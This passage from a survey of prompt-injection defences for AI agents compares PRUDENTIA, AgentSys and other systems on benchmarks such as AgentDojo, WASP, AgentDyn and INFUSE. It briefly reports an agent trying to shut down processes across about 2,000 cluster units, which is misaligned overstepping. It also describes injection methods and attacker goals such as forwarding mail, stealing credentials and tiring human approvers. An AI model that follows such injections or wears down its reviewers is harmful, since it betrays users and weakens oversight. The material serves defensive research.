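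That run needed no interventions, but a stranger's calendar invitation was in the agent's context when it reported the link. An injection in the invitation could have made the agent give the user a link to a fake site, and the policies would not have stopped it.

Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar option for private data, which would have let the user declare a whole document safe to share. They preferred to have the user approve each message, because whether sharing is appropriate depends on the recipient and the situation.

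### Results on AgentDojo

The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed without human intervention, in runs with no attacks. "Basic with labels" means the ordinary agent loop with policy checks but no hidden text.

| Model | Basic | Basic with labels | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 24.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
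| o4-mini | 32.8% | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed about as many tasks alone as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals (72.3%). By this measure, the constraints did not reduce that model's utility. With o3-mini the gap was small, at 59.1% for PRUDENTIA and 62.5% for the basic agent.

The next table gives the load, averaged over five repetitions of the benchmark:

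| Model | Basic | Basic with labels | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

Labels alone removed 22% to 34% of the approvals without changing how many tasks the agent could complete. FIDES, which also hides text, helped much less consistently. With o4-mini and GPT-5, it needed slightly more approvals than the basic agent with labels, though it also completed more tasks. PRUDENTIA with GPT-5 needed about one intervention for every eleven completed tasks, while the basic agent needed about three for every four.

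GPT-4o is the exception, as it did better with FIDES than with PRUDENTIA when working alone. Kolluri and colleagues say that models trained to reason at length cope better with hidden variables and policies. GPT-4o's results also show that the load can understate how many approvals are needed. Its load with FIDES was 7.8, but FIDES completed only 56.3% of tasks with unlimited approvals, against 72.2% for the basic agent, so the total leaves out many tasks that might have needed approval.

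By rough estimates for GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA also cost 1.9 to 2.5 times as much per task as FIDES, and 4 to 10 times as much as the basic agent with labels, because it uses long instructions and planning steps. Even so, the average task cost less than seven cents, which is probably less than the cost of a few seconds of an office worker's attention.

### WASP: hiding what strangers write on a web page

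Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA as a browser agent on *WASP*, a benchmark by Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) that runs isolated, working copies of GitLab and Reddit. The attacker can write only where an ordinary user could, such as in a GitLab issue or a Reddit post. The 21 attacker goals include deleting the user's project, adding the attacker's access key and changing the email address on the user's account.

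Evtimov and colleagues measured separately whether an agent began to follow an injection and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Agents in their tests began to follow injections between 16% and 86% of the time but achieved the goal at most 17% of the time, often because they weren't capable enough to finish. Kolluri and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it diverted the agent at all, a stricter test for a defence.

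A browser agent of this kind reads a text outline of each page. For PRUDENTIA, code replaced the text of posts and issues with variables and left the site's own buttons and menus visible. Clicking, typing and opening an address required a trusted context, while scrolling and hovering did not. No attack diverted PRUDENTIA, and it needed no approvals with any model. The other results were:

| Model | Site | Attack success rate, basic | Approvals per task, basic | Utility, basic | Utility, PRUDENTIA |
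|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GitLab | 20.8% | 2.87 | 64.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | Reddit | 47.2% | 1.56 | 36.1% | 55.6% |
| o1 | GitLab | 29.2% | 3.08 | 62.5% | 85.4% |
| o1 | Reddit | 36.1% | 1.67 | 47.2% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | GitLab | 14.6% | 3.65 | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| o3-mini | Reddit | 61.1% | 1.08 | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| o4-mini | GitLab | 25.0% | 3.06 | 64.6% | 72.9% |
| o4-mini | Reddit | 52.8% | 1.00 | 36.1% | 63.9% |

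PRUDENTIA completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every row of the table because the injections often confused the basic agent but never reached PRUDENTIA's planner. The table is slightly unfair to the basic agent because it counts both the attacks and the approvals meant to stop them.

WASP is also an easy test of utility for this kind of defence. It has only two kinds of user task, posting a comment and reacting to a post (with an upvote or a thumbs-up), and neither is data-dependent. An agent can write "we are working on it" under an issue without reading the issue. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES would do about as well as PRUDENTIA on WASP.

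In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) made the GitLab comment task harder by requiring the agent to post one reply if the issue mentioned critical data loss and a different reply if it didn't. They also rewrote the attacks, because the originals no longer worked on recent models. Their own defence hides user-written text in a similar way, but lets the planner receive short fixed-form answers, such as yes or no, from a quarantined model. Attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4 and never against the defended version, which still completed every task. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the issue text as trusted, attacks succeeded 6% of the time.

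PRUDENTIA could probably do this task too, by having the quarantined model write the correct reply into a variable. A request to fix whatever the issue describes would be a better test, but WASP has no tasks like that.

An agent that never asks for approval can still act on the wrong item. In an example from Nikolić and colleagues, a user asks the agent to invite someone to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are hidden from the agent, so it asks the quarantined model whether each one matches and uses the first project that gets a "yes". An attacker who can plant a project in the list and fool the quarantined model can make the agent invite the person to the wrong project.

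### How well people approve

The load measures how many questions a person has to answer, not whether the answers are right. Kolluri and colleagues assumed on AgentDojo that a person would approve every unpermitted call in a successful run and would stop any action caused by an injection. They warn that frequent requests lead people to approve without looking, which researchers call approval fatigue.

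The best measurement of how often people refuse dangerous requests comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than developers who are. Anthropic also published the study to justify removing most permission requests. But real users of Claude Code also approve 97% of these requests.

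Many users avoid approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. A request may also show a command without its effects. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` permits whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the related point that the action itself may not contain the information a person needs.

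Fatigue is in one way an argument for PRUDENTIA, because a person who answers seven questions should be able to give each more attention than a person who answers fifty. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending more actions for review can make the outcome less safe. That result comes from modelling, not an experiment with people.

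An experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, is less encouraging. In it, 113 people without software jobs supervised an assistant through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of those seven. A second group first set general rules, such as "ask me before spending money", which cut the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9. That group approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions it was asked about, so fewer questions did not make people stricter.

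The unrequested actions weren't attacks, and a user might welcome some of them, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. People in the second group could also ban a category of action in advance, so they weren't asked about the actions they most disliked. Even counting those bans, the second group blocked fewer of the seven actions than the first.

The baseline in Kolluri and colleagues' argument has also changed. Since August 2026, Claude Code on several plans has by default let a classifier review each action instead of asking the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. An unconstrained agent with such a classifier needs few approvals, so labels are no longer the only way to avoid them. Labels still offer a different guarantee, because rewording an injection doesn't get it past a label check, whereas the classifier missed 7% of synthetic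 attacks in a separate test even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

A label check also can't detect an agent's mistakes. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, and doesn't mention an injection. PRUDENTIA's policies would have allowed this if the context was trusted. Kolluri and colleagues say that labels can replace human approval only for protection against attacks, so a cautious user would want more approvals than the load suggests.

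### What a mistaken endorsement allows

Suppose the email with the ten-item list comes from an attacker, and the seventh item tells the agent to forward the user's mail to an outside address. If the user approves actions one by one, they see a request to send private mail to a stranger and can refuse it. If the user endorses the whole email after reading the first few lines, no such request appears.

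The agent's context remains trusted after the endorsement, so the trusted-action policy permits payments, deletions and password changes. The agent can also send messages to anyone, because a message has to satisfy only one of FIDES's two policies. One wrong answer therefore removes both protections, and the labels don't reveal the mistake later.

An attacker can't make PRUDENTIA skip the question, because ordinary code enforces it, but can still write an email that looks harmless to a person in a hurry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries. Reading without endorsement has a similar problem, since a hijacked planner could send the user one request after another until the user stops reading them.

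Better approval requests might help. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those users probably wanted a different approach, but the figure suggests that people engage with a question about the whole job. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the request to later work and suggest showing the data's labels and origin. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, which describes prototypes for GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and other products, likewise proposes showing where untrusted data came from and who would receive private data.

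Other systems ask the user to approve something narrower than a document. Kravchenko and colleagues tie each approval to one exact tool call, with no effect on later calls. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents' long-term memory, has the user confirm one exact value for one named tool, such as the account number for a payment tool. Nikolić and colleagues let the user approve, reject or edit a single free-text answer before the planner sees it.

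| What the user approves | What the approval then permits |
|---|---|
| A whole document (PRUDENTIA) | Any later action, while the context stays trusted |
| One answer from a quarantined model (Nikolić and colleagues) | The planner reads that answer |
| One value for one tool (*PerMIT*) | The agent uses that value with that tool, now or later |
| One exact call (Kravchenko and colleagues) | That call, once |

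Confirming even a single value can permit more than the user expects. In *PerMIT*, a user who confirms an account number to pay one bill also allows the agent to use it for other payments. Jiang and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that untrusted values from memory can reach a sensitive tool only through such a confirmation, but the proof assumes that whatever the user confirms deserves trust. Approving exact calls limits the effect of a mistake the most, but the to-do list would then need ten approvals again.

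## Reading in separate contexts: AgentSys

When PRUDENTIA's planner reveals an email, the text stays in its context for the rest of the task. An ordinary agent keeps everything it reads in its context, so an injection in the first email can affect every action the model chooses afterwards.

The February 2026 paper on the AgentSys defence measured how much this persistence matters. In four-step tasks, injections that arrived in the first round succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for those that arrived in the second round and 5.9% for those in the third.

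Repeated exposure is probably only part of the explanation. An injection in the first round can influence three tool calls, compared with one for an injection in the third round. If each call gave the attacker an independent 5.9% chance of success, a first-round injection would succeed only about 17% of the time. The model may also be easier to redirect before it has made much progress on the user's task, or the attacker's goal may take several steps to complete.

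### A main agent and its workers

Operating systems give each running program its own memory, so that one program can't read or corrupt another's. AgentSys does something similar with context windows. A main agent deals with the user and keeps the history, while short-lived workers read what the tools return. A tool call goes like this:

1. The main agent chooses a tool and declares the form of the answer it wants, such as a list of colleagues with a name and an email address for each.
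2. The program runs the tool and gives the raw result to a new worker with a fresh context.
3. The worker extracts the requested fields. If it needs more information, it can call another tool, and a further worker reads that result.
4. The program checks the answer, adds it to the main agent's history and throws away the worker's context.

The main agent has to declare the form before the tool runs, so a malicious result can't persuade it to ask for more. In the notation for the ordinary agent loop, the program added each raw result *r*ₜ to the history. AgentSys adds a shorter value *v*ₜ instead, which the worker *W* produces from the raw result, the declared form *f*ₜ and a list *s*ₜ of the tool calls so far:

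*v*ₜ = *W*(*r*ₜ, *f*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ + *a*ₜ + *v*ₜ

The worker sees neither the user's request nor the main agent's history. It resembles the quarantined model in the dual LLM pattern, except that it can call tools. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the main agent reads the worker's answers and can use them to choose its next step, so it can handle many data-dependent tasks without writing a complete plan in advance.

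The designers intend only the declared fields to return, but the check in step 4 accepts any answer that is a valid object in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The declared form guides the worker's answer, but the code doesn't compare the two field by field.

### The validator and the sanitiser

A hijacked worker with tools could do harm without returning anything to the main agent. AgentSys therefore has a validator, a separate model that approves or refuses a worker's call to any tool that could change something outside the agent, for example by sending a message, buying something or editing a file. A language model sorts the tools in advance into those that act and those that only read, and counts doubtful cases as tools that act. The validator doesn't check workers' calls to read-only tools, or any call by the main agent.

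The validator receives the user's request, the list of tool calls so far and the proposed call, but no raw tool results. This keeps most of the attacker's text away from the validator. However, a hijacked worker writes the arguments of the proposed call, so an attacker could try to use them to pass the validator a message. The exemption for reading tools may be another gap, because fetching a web address can send data out.

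If the validator refuses a call, another model, called the sanitiser, deletes anything in the raw result that looks like an instruction. The worker then starts again on the cleaned text with the same declared form. Each tool result has a fixed number of retries, after which the worker returns a standard error message. An attacker can make that part of the task fail, but can't keep the agent running forever.

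### One task with and without separate contexts

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise this week's project emails and send the summary to the user's manager. One email says that the new deadline is in a shared file. Another, from an outsider, contains an instruction to send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address.

The main agent calls the mailbox tool and declares two text fields, `summary` and `deadline`. A worker reads the emails and opens the shared file. Opening the file needs no approval because it is a read-only action. A second worker reads the file and returns the date.

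Now suppose the first worker obeys the outsider and tries to send the top email. The validator sees that the user asked only for a summary to the manager, and refuses. The sanitiser deletes the outsider's instruction, and the worker starts again and returns the two fields. Just before the main agent sends the summary, its context differs from an ordinary agent's as follows:

| Content | Ordinary agent | AgentSys's main agent |
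|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Present | Present |
| The agent's own tool requests | Present | Present, with the declared forms |
| The emails | Full text, including the injection | Absent |
| The shared file | Full text | Absent |
| The blocked attempt to send the top email | Not applicable | Absent |
| The `summary` and `deadline` fields | Not applicable | Present |

If the user then asks the agent to pay an invoice, the ordinary agent still has the outsider's instruction in its history when it makes the payment. AgentSys's main agent has only the two fields, which are harmless unless the worker copied the instruction into one of them.

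### Attacks on AgentDojo

The designers tested AgentSys on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Each figure averages the benchmark's four applications with equal weight, and the utility figures come from runs without attacks.

| Version | Utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 63.5% | 30.66% |
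| Workers only | 56.1% | 2.19% |
| Workers and validator | 57.7% | 1.54% |
| Workers, with the sanitiser cleaning every result | 50.9% | 0.18% |
| Validator and sanitiser, no workers | 62.5% | 8.62% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.78% |

Separate contexts provide most of the protection. Running the sanitiser on every result was safest, but it also removed information that the tasks needed, which is a good reason to run it only after a refusal.

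The 0.78% corresponds to six successful attacks, four of them in banking, among 949 pairs of user task and attack. The undefended agent's percentages seem to come from an older version of the benchmark with fewer workspace attacks, but this could hardly explain such a large gap.

CaMeL stopped every attack in the same tests but completed only 30.0% of tasks. GPT-4o-mini is probably not good at writing whole programs in advance, since CaMeL did much better with o3. Progent, the list of permissions that Narisetty and colleagues tested, had a utility of 63.4% and an attack success rate of 7.17%.

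Two further attacks targeted AgentSys's design. The first told the worker to add an extra field to its answer and put the attacker's instruction there. This raised the attack success rate to 1.43%, or nine successes. Code that rejected undeclared fields would block the extra field, but not an instruction inside a declared one. The second attack used PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the injection after seeing why it failed. It succeeded 2.06% of the time overall and 6.94% of the time in banking.

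These increases are small, but two attacks on one small model are a much weaker test than the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues.

### A second benchmark: ASB

The attacks in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) work differently. The benchmark has ten scenarios, such as IT management and finance, with five user tasks in each. It has 20 ordinary tools across all the agents and 400 attack tools. For an indirect injection, the attacker adds an attack tool to the agent's toolkit and hides an instruction to use it in the output of an ordinary tool. For example, a user might ask a system administrator's agent to patch old software, while the hidden instruction is to delete a customer database.

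The attack counts as successful if the agent uses the attacker's tool. Zhang and colleagues found that indirect injections succeeded 44.55% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, averaged over five ways of wording them. Across 13 models, simple delimiters lowered the average rate only from 28.0% to 25.0%. AgentSys, also using GPT-4o-mini, had an attack success rate of 4.25%.

ASB is a less exact test of utility than AgentDojo because it counts a task as completed if the agent used all the required tools. An agent that patched the wrong server could still get credit. The attacks are also unusually easy to prevent without AgentSys, since a developer could keep the attacker's tool out of the toolkit by fixing the list of tools in advance. The low rate on ASB is therefore mainly evidence that AgentSys's protection isn't specific to the four applications in AgentDojo.

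### Results with other models

With other models, AgentSys always reduced attacks on AgentDojo, but its effect on utility varied a great deal:

| Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, AgentSys | Attack success rate, undefended | Attack success rate, AgentSys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 64.4% | 30.66% | 0.78% |
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 76.7% | 51.68% | 2.54% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.8% | 74.9% | 3.79% | 0.28% |
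| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.3% | 84.1% | 7.84% | 1.15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.5% | 72.7% | 36.90% | 4.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% | 26.4% | 14.11% | 3.45% |

GPT-5.1, the newest model in the table, already resisted most of these fixed attacks. AgentSys could prevent only a few more, and it lowered utility by almost ten percentage points. Utility fell even more with the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, perhaps because the model had difficulty declaring suitable forms or filling them in. In workspace tasks, its utility fell from 45% to 7.5%.

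On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys also used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent (3.25 million compared with 0.82 million). Progent used 2.60 million and CaMeL used 6.09 million. AgentSys keeps the main agent's context shorter, but each tool call needs a worker, and some also need a validator, a sanitiser and a second attempt.

### Whether a shorter context makes the agent more useful

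The designers claim that AgentSys can improve utility as well as security, because the main agent stays focused on the user's request when its context isn't filled with long emails and failed attempts. But with GPT-4o-mini the improvement is less than one percentage point, and it depends on how the average is calculated, because AgentDojo has 40 workspace tasks and only 16 banking tasks. If every task counts equally, AgentSys did slightly worse, completing 64 of the 97 tasks while the undefended agent completed 66. By that count, GPT-4o is the only one of the six models that did better with AgentSys.

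The version with workers alone also fits the claim poorly, because it gives the main agent the same short context but its utility was seven points lower than the undefended agent's. Adding the validator and sanitiser raised utility by eight points, although there were no attacks for them to stop. They may have prevented workers from taking needless actions, or some of these differences may be due to chance.

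The results for longer tasks are more favourable. The designers separated tasks that needed up to three tool calls from those that needed more. The undefended agent did slightly better than AgentSys on the shorter tasks, but AgentSys did best on the longer ones, ahead of the undefended agent and two other defences, Progent and DRIFT. None of the successful attacks on AgentSys occurred in tasks with four or more tool calls, but so few attacks succeeded that this is only weak evidence that AgentSys becomes safer as tasks get longer.

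AgentDojo's tasks are short compared with a long web search, where context length matters more. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer hard questions by making dozens of searches. Accuracy fell sharply as the context grew. The agents often gave up or offered an answer they doubted well before they ran out of context space, and more often when the context was full of failed searches. Telling them to keep searching made almost no difference.

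Xia and colleagues then compared seven ways of keeping the context short, including one where the main agent gives jobs to sub-agents that return only summaries. With Qwen3.5-397B, using sub-agents worked best, raising average accuracy from 54.4% to 64.9%. With GLM-4.7, it raised accuracy from 51.8% to 57.5%, but the other six methods all did better. Sub-agents also led to much more searching. On the hardest of the three benchmarks, the Qwen agent's average tool calls rose from 21.7 to 57.4. Some of the gain therefore came from extra work that the shorter context made possible.

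Removing text from an agent's context can also hurt its performance. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine mostly small or old models artificial tasks, such as keeping track of several account balances through a series of changes. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third when the models had the full history, and by about half when the history was shortened. Mittal attributes the steeper drop to the loss of the agent's own earlier reasoning, and concludes that performance declines because of the number of steps, not the length of the context.

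AgentSys's main agent keeps its own tool requests and the returned values, so it should lose less than the models in that experiment, but it still loses every detail it didn't ask for. If an email in the project example warned that the deadline depended on a missing permit, the main agent would learn this only if the worker included it in the summary. An ordinary agent could notice the warning later, when the user asks whether the project is on track. The designers acknowledge that declaring the right fields is hard when the agent is exploring and doesn't yet know what it will find.

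### Instructions inside a returned field

A declared form limits where text can appear, but a text field can still contain an instruction. A worker that is asked for a colleague's name could return "Alice" followed by an instruction to ignore the user's request. In the project example, the `summary` field could end by saying that the manager also needs a copy of the user's latest bank statement sent to a new address. The main agent reads this and may act on it. Nothing in AgentSys would then block the email, because the validator never checks the main agent's calls.

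Another experiment suggests that injected text often gets this far. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, split an email assistant into two agents. A reader sees the emails but can only store a summary, and an actor can send mail but sees only the summary. They started with 22,899 attacks from an earlier public contest and kept the 649 that beat a single agent using GPT-5-mini. Those 649 attacks then succeeded at the following rates:

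| Design | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One agent, with a summary in JSON | 14.18% |
| Two agents, with a summary in ordinary text | 0.31% |
| Two agents, with a summary in JSON | 0.0% |

As in AgentSys, separating the contexts helped much more than the format of the answer did. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Cheng and Tsao chose attacks that had succeeded once against the single agent, and some might have failed on a second try even without a defence. They also didn't test attacks designed to survive the summary.

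Injected content still appeared in 63.7% of the summaries in the version with no successful attacks. A simple filter looked for email addresses, tool commands and common attack phrases, but Cheng and Tsao let flagged summaries through to measure how much injected content reached the actor. The actor therefore received parts of many injections but didn't act on them. Cheng and Tsao suggest that an injection stops being persuasive once a summary removes the story around it. This protection depends on how the model responds, so it isn't guaranteed to stop an attacker who writes an injection with the summary in mind. The JSON form also had a field for action items, where an instruction would fit naturally.

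As with the output types in FIDES, a stricter form for sub-agents' answers would give the attacker less room to manipulate the main agent. In *L3M* (2026), a sub-agent's answer must be one of three fixed words. AgentSys can also ask for numbers and yes-or-no answers, and a developer could require them wherever possible, provided that code enforces the types. But a main agent needs free text to write a summary or carry out the jobs in a to-do list. A false answer can also do harm without containing any instruction. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that attacks using false data posing as trusted data succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that stopped almost all injected instructions.

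If an injected instruction does get into a returned field, it stays in the main agent's history, which is what AgentSys is meant to prevent. AgentDojo can't measure how serious this is over a long conversation because, as *SPA* (2026) points out, it doesn't test agents that keep their context between requests, where an injection could have no effect until a later request makes it relevant. Starting a new conversation may not remove the injection either. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) describes how injections can survive in an agent's saved memories, files and databases. If a worker copies the outsider's email into a project file, the injection stays there after the worker's context is deleted, and the next worker to open the file will read it.

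## Independent tests on changing tasks: AgentDyn and INFUSE

Most results for these defences come from their designers, and most come from AgentDojo, where the agent can usually plan the whole task from the user's request. To pay the bill in a named file, for example, it always reads the file and then sends the money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as forcing the agent to change its plan as it works. Costa and colleagues had classed 20 as data-dependent, but their definition also covers tasks whose conditions can be written into the plan in advance, such as adding an event only if an email proposes a meeting.

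AgentDyn is a benchmark of 60 tasks, each of which requires the agent to change its plan and follow an instruction it finds in outside text.

### A purchase that needs a code from the inbox

In one AgentDyn scenario, a user asks an agent to buy something from an online shop. The shop responds to the checkout request with a notice that the account needs verification and that a one-time password is in the user's inbox. The agent has to find the password in the inbox, enter it and finish the purchase.

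The user never mentioned email, so a plan based on the request alone would probably end at the checkout. The notice also resembles an injection, since it is outside text containing a new instruction for the agent. In other scenarios, a website contains an instruction to fill in a form, or a friend's email contains a list of jobs. The simulated applications respond to the agent's actions, so submitting a form can trigger an email with an invoice attached.

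The tasks are also longer than AgentDojo's and involve more tools:

| Average per task | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Available tools | 19.9 | 33.3 |
| Steps | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Applications involved | 1.4 | 3.2 |

AgentDyn has 60 tasks, 20 each for shopping, GitHub and daily life. Li and colleagues paired them with 28 attacker goals to make 560 test cases. They placed the injections only where a stranger could plausibly write, such as a web page's advertising space.

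AgentDyn treats some instructions as helpful that a cautious user might not want an agent to follow. For instance, the simulated bank emails a code to verify any transfer above $500. If the agent fetches that code itself, the check no longer shows that a person approved the payment. In another scenario, a friend emails the username and password of her shopping account and asks for a light bulb. A defence that stops the agent here fails the task, although a real user might prefer to be asked.

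Agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. The utility figures therefore measure what an agent can do when nobody is available to approve its actions, like the TCR@0 measure that Kolluri and colleagues proposed.

### Results with GPT-4o

| Defence | What it does | Utility, no attack | Utility, under attack | Attack success rate |
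|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | Discards a tool result if it detects an injection | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | Detects injections | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool filter | Chooses the tools in advance | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Writes the whole program in advance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
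| Progent | Checks each tool call against permissions | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans in advance, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | Uses a different model, trained to resist injections | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Undefended GPT-4o completed about half of the tasks under attack on both benchmarks. Most of the defended versions also stayed above 50% on AgentDojo, but many fell sharply on AgentDyn. AgentDyn has only 60 tasks, so each one changes the score by 1.7 percentage points, and small differences in the table mean little. But GPT-4o completed 32 tasks without a defence and four with Progent, a gap much too large to be chance.

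### How each constraint blocked useful work

In the shopping example, the tool filter would probably keep the shop's tools and remove the mailbox, so the agent could not get its code.

CaMeL's planner has to write its program before the shop sends the notice. It could include a step for fetching a code if it expected one, but CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models tested. Its attack success rate of zero is therefore not evidence of security. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the fixed program. Missing policies may also have contributed, because CaMeL needs rules written for each set of applications. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose team overlaps with AgentDyn's, left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn runs because of this requirement.

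Progent restricts tool calls but lets the planner read everything. A language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tools and arguments, which it can revise during the task. Li and colleagues found that the model struggled to choose the right permissions from a large set of tools. Its mistakes accumulated until Progent blocked almost every useful tool late in the task. With Progent, a GPT-4o agent completed 15% of the GitHub tasks but none of the shopping tasks, which offer 39 tools.

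Li and colleagues' result may also understate what Progent can do. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) used released code for running Progent on AgentDyn and notes that it leaves revisions to the permissions off by default. Li and colleagues may have used the same setting, although they describe Progent as revising permissions during the run.

DRIFT also starts with a plan, but a model can approve changes to it along the way. This helped DRIFT keep more utility than the other three designs that restrict actions, though GPT-4o still lost almost half its utility under DRIFT.

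Detectors failed for a different reason. An instruction to log in before paying is normal on a checkout page but suspicious in a product review, so a detector that checks only the wording can't reliably tell the two apart. PIGuard and ProtectAI removed the instructions that the tasks depended on. PromptGuard2 did not reduce task performance when there were no attacks, but when it detected an injection, it also discarded the useful information in the same tool result.

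Li and several of the same colleagues had designed DRIFT and PIGuard, so the test was independent only for the other defences. They reported PIGuard's failure plainly, but other researchers should test DRIFT's lead over the other restrictions.

Better models completed more tasks without a defence, but the restrictions remained expensive:

| Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, Progent | Utility, DRIFT | Attack success rate, undefended |
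|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 16.7% | 28.3% | 0.9% |

Progent lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's utility by 55 points to prevent attacks that succeeded less than 1% of the time without it. The test probably understates Progent's benefit, because Li and colleagues used fixed attacks that they acknowledge are weak against the newest models.

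### The trained model

Meta SecAlign did best overall, but its utility under attack was far below the roughly 80% it achieved on AgentDojo, and attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time, up from 1.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that training may be a more practical defence than the others they tested.

Meta SecAlign is hard to compare with its base model, Llama 3.3 70B, because the base model completed only 10% of tasks without attacks, against 55% for Meta SecAlign. There were no injections to resist in those tasks, so the training or the test set-up must have made the model better at using tools. A more capable agent can also carry out more of an attacker's goals, which may hide some of the security benefit. But the 9.0% is for a fixed attack, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks almost always beat this defence.

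### INFUSE: agents that type shell commands

AgentDyn's agents choose from a list of tools with named arguments. Many coding agents can also type commands into a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could run one shell command per turn in an isolated environment. The benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, organising files and deploying software, and 56 attacks, with goals such as stealing credentials or weakening a project's security settings. Across 19 undefended models, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average.

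Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent and CaMeL to the shell and tested each on about 200 pairs of task and attack per model:

| Model | Attack success rate, undefended | Attack success rate, CaMeL-style | Attack success rate, Progent | Utility, undefended | Utility, CaMeL-style | Utility, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
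| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Neither control measurably reduced attacks on any model. The only change too large to attribute to chance was an increase when Progent was added to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The cause is unclear, but a spending limit cut short that model's runs in the main benchmark, so its attack rate without a defence may be too low. Progent also reduced utility by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with utility scores.

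Meta SecAlign was the only one of these three defences to improve security measurably. In a comparison on 400 pairs, it reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 29.6% to 7.8% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

### Why the INFUSE result doesn't settle the matter

Nguyen and colleagues say that their conclusions apply only to their own adaptations of Progent and CaMeL. Progent was designed for tool calls with a fixed structure, such as "send email" with a named recipient. A shell command has no fixed structure, so the researchers had to split each command into parts and check those against a list of permissions based on the task.

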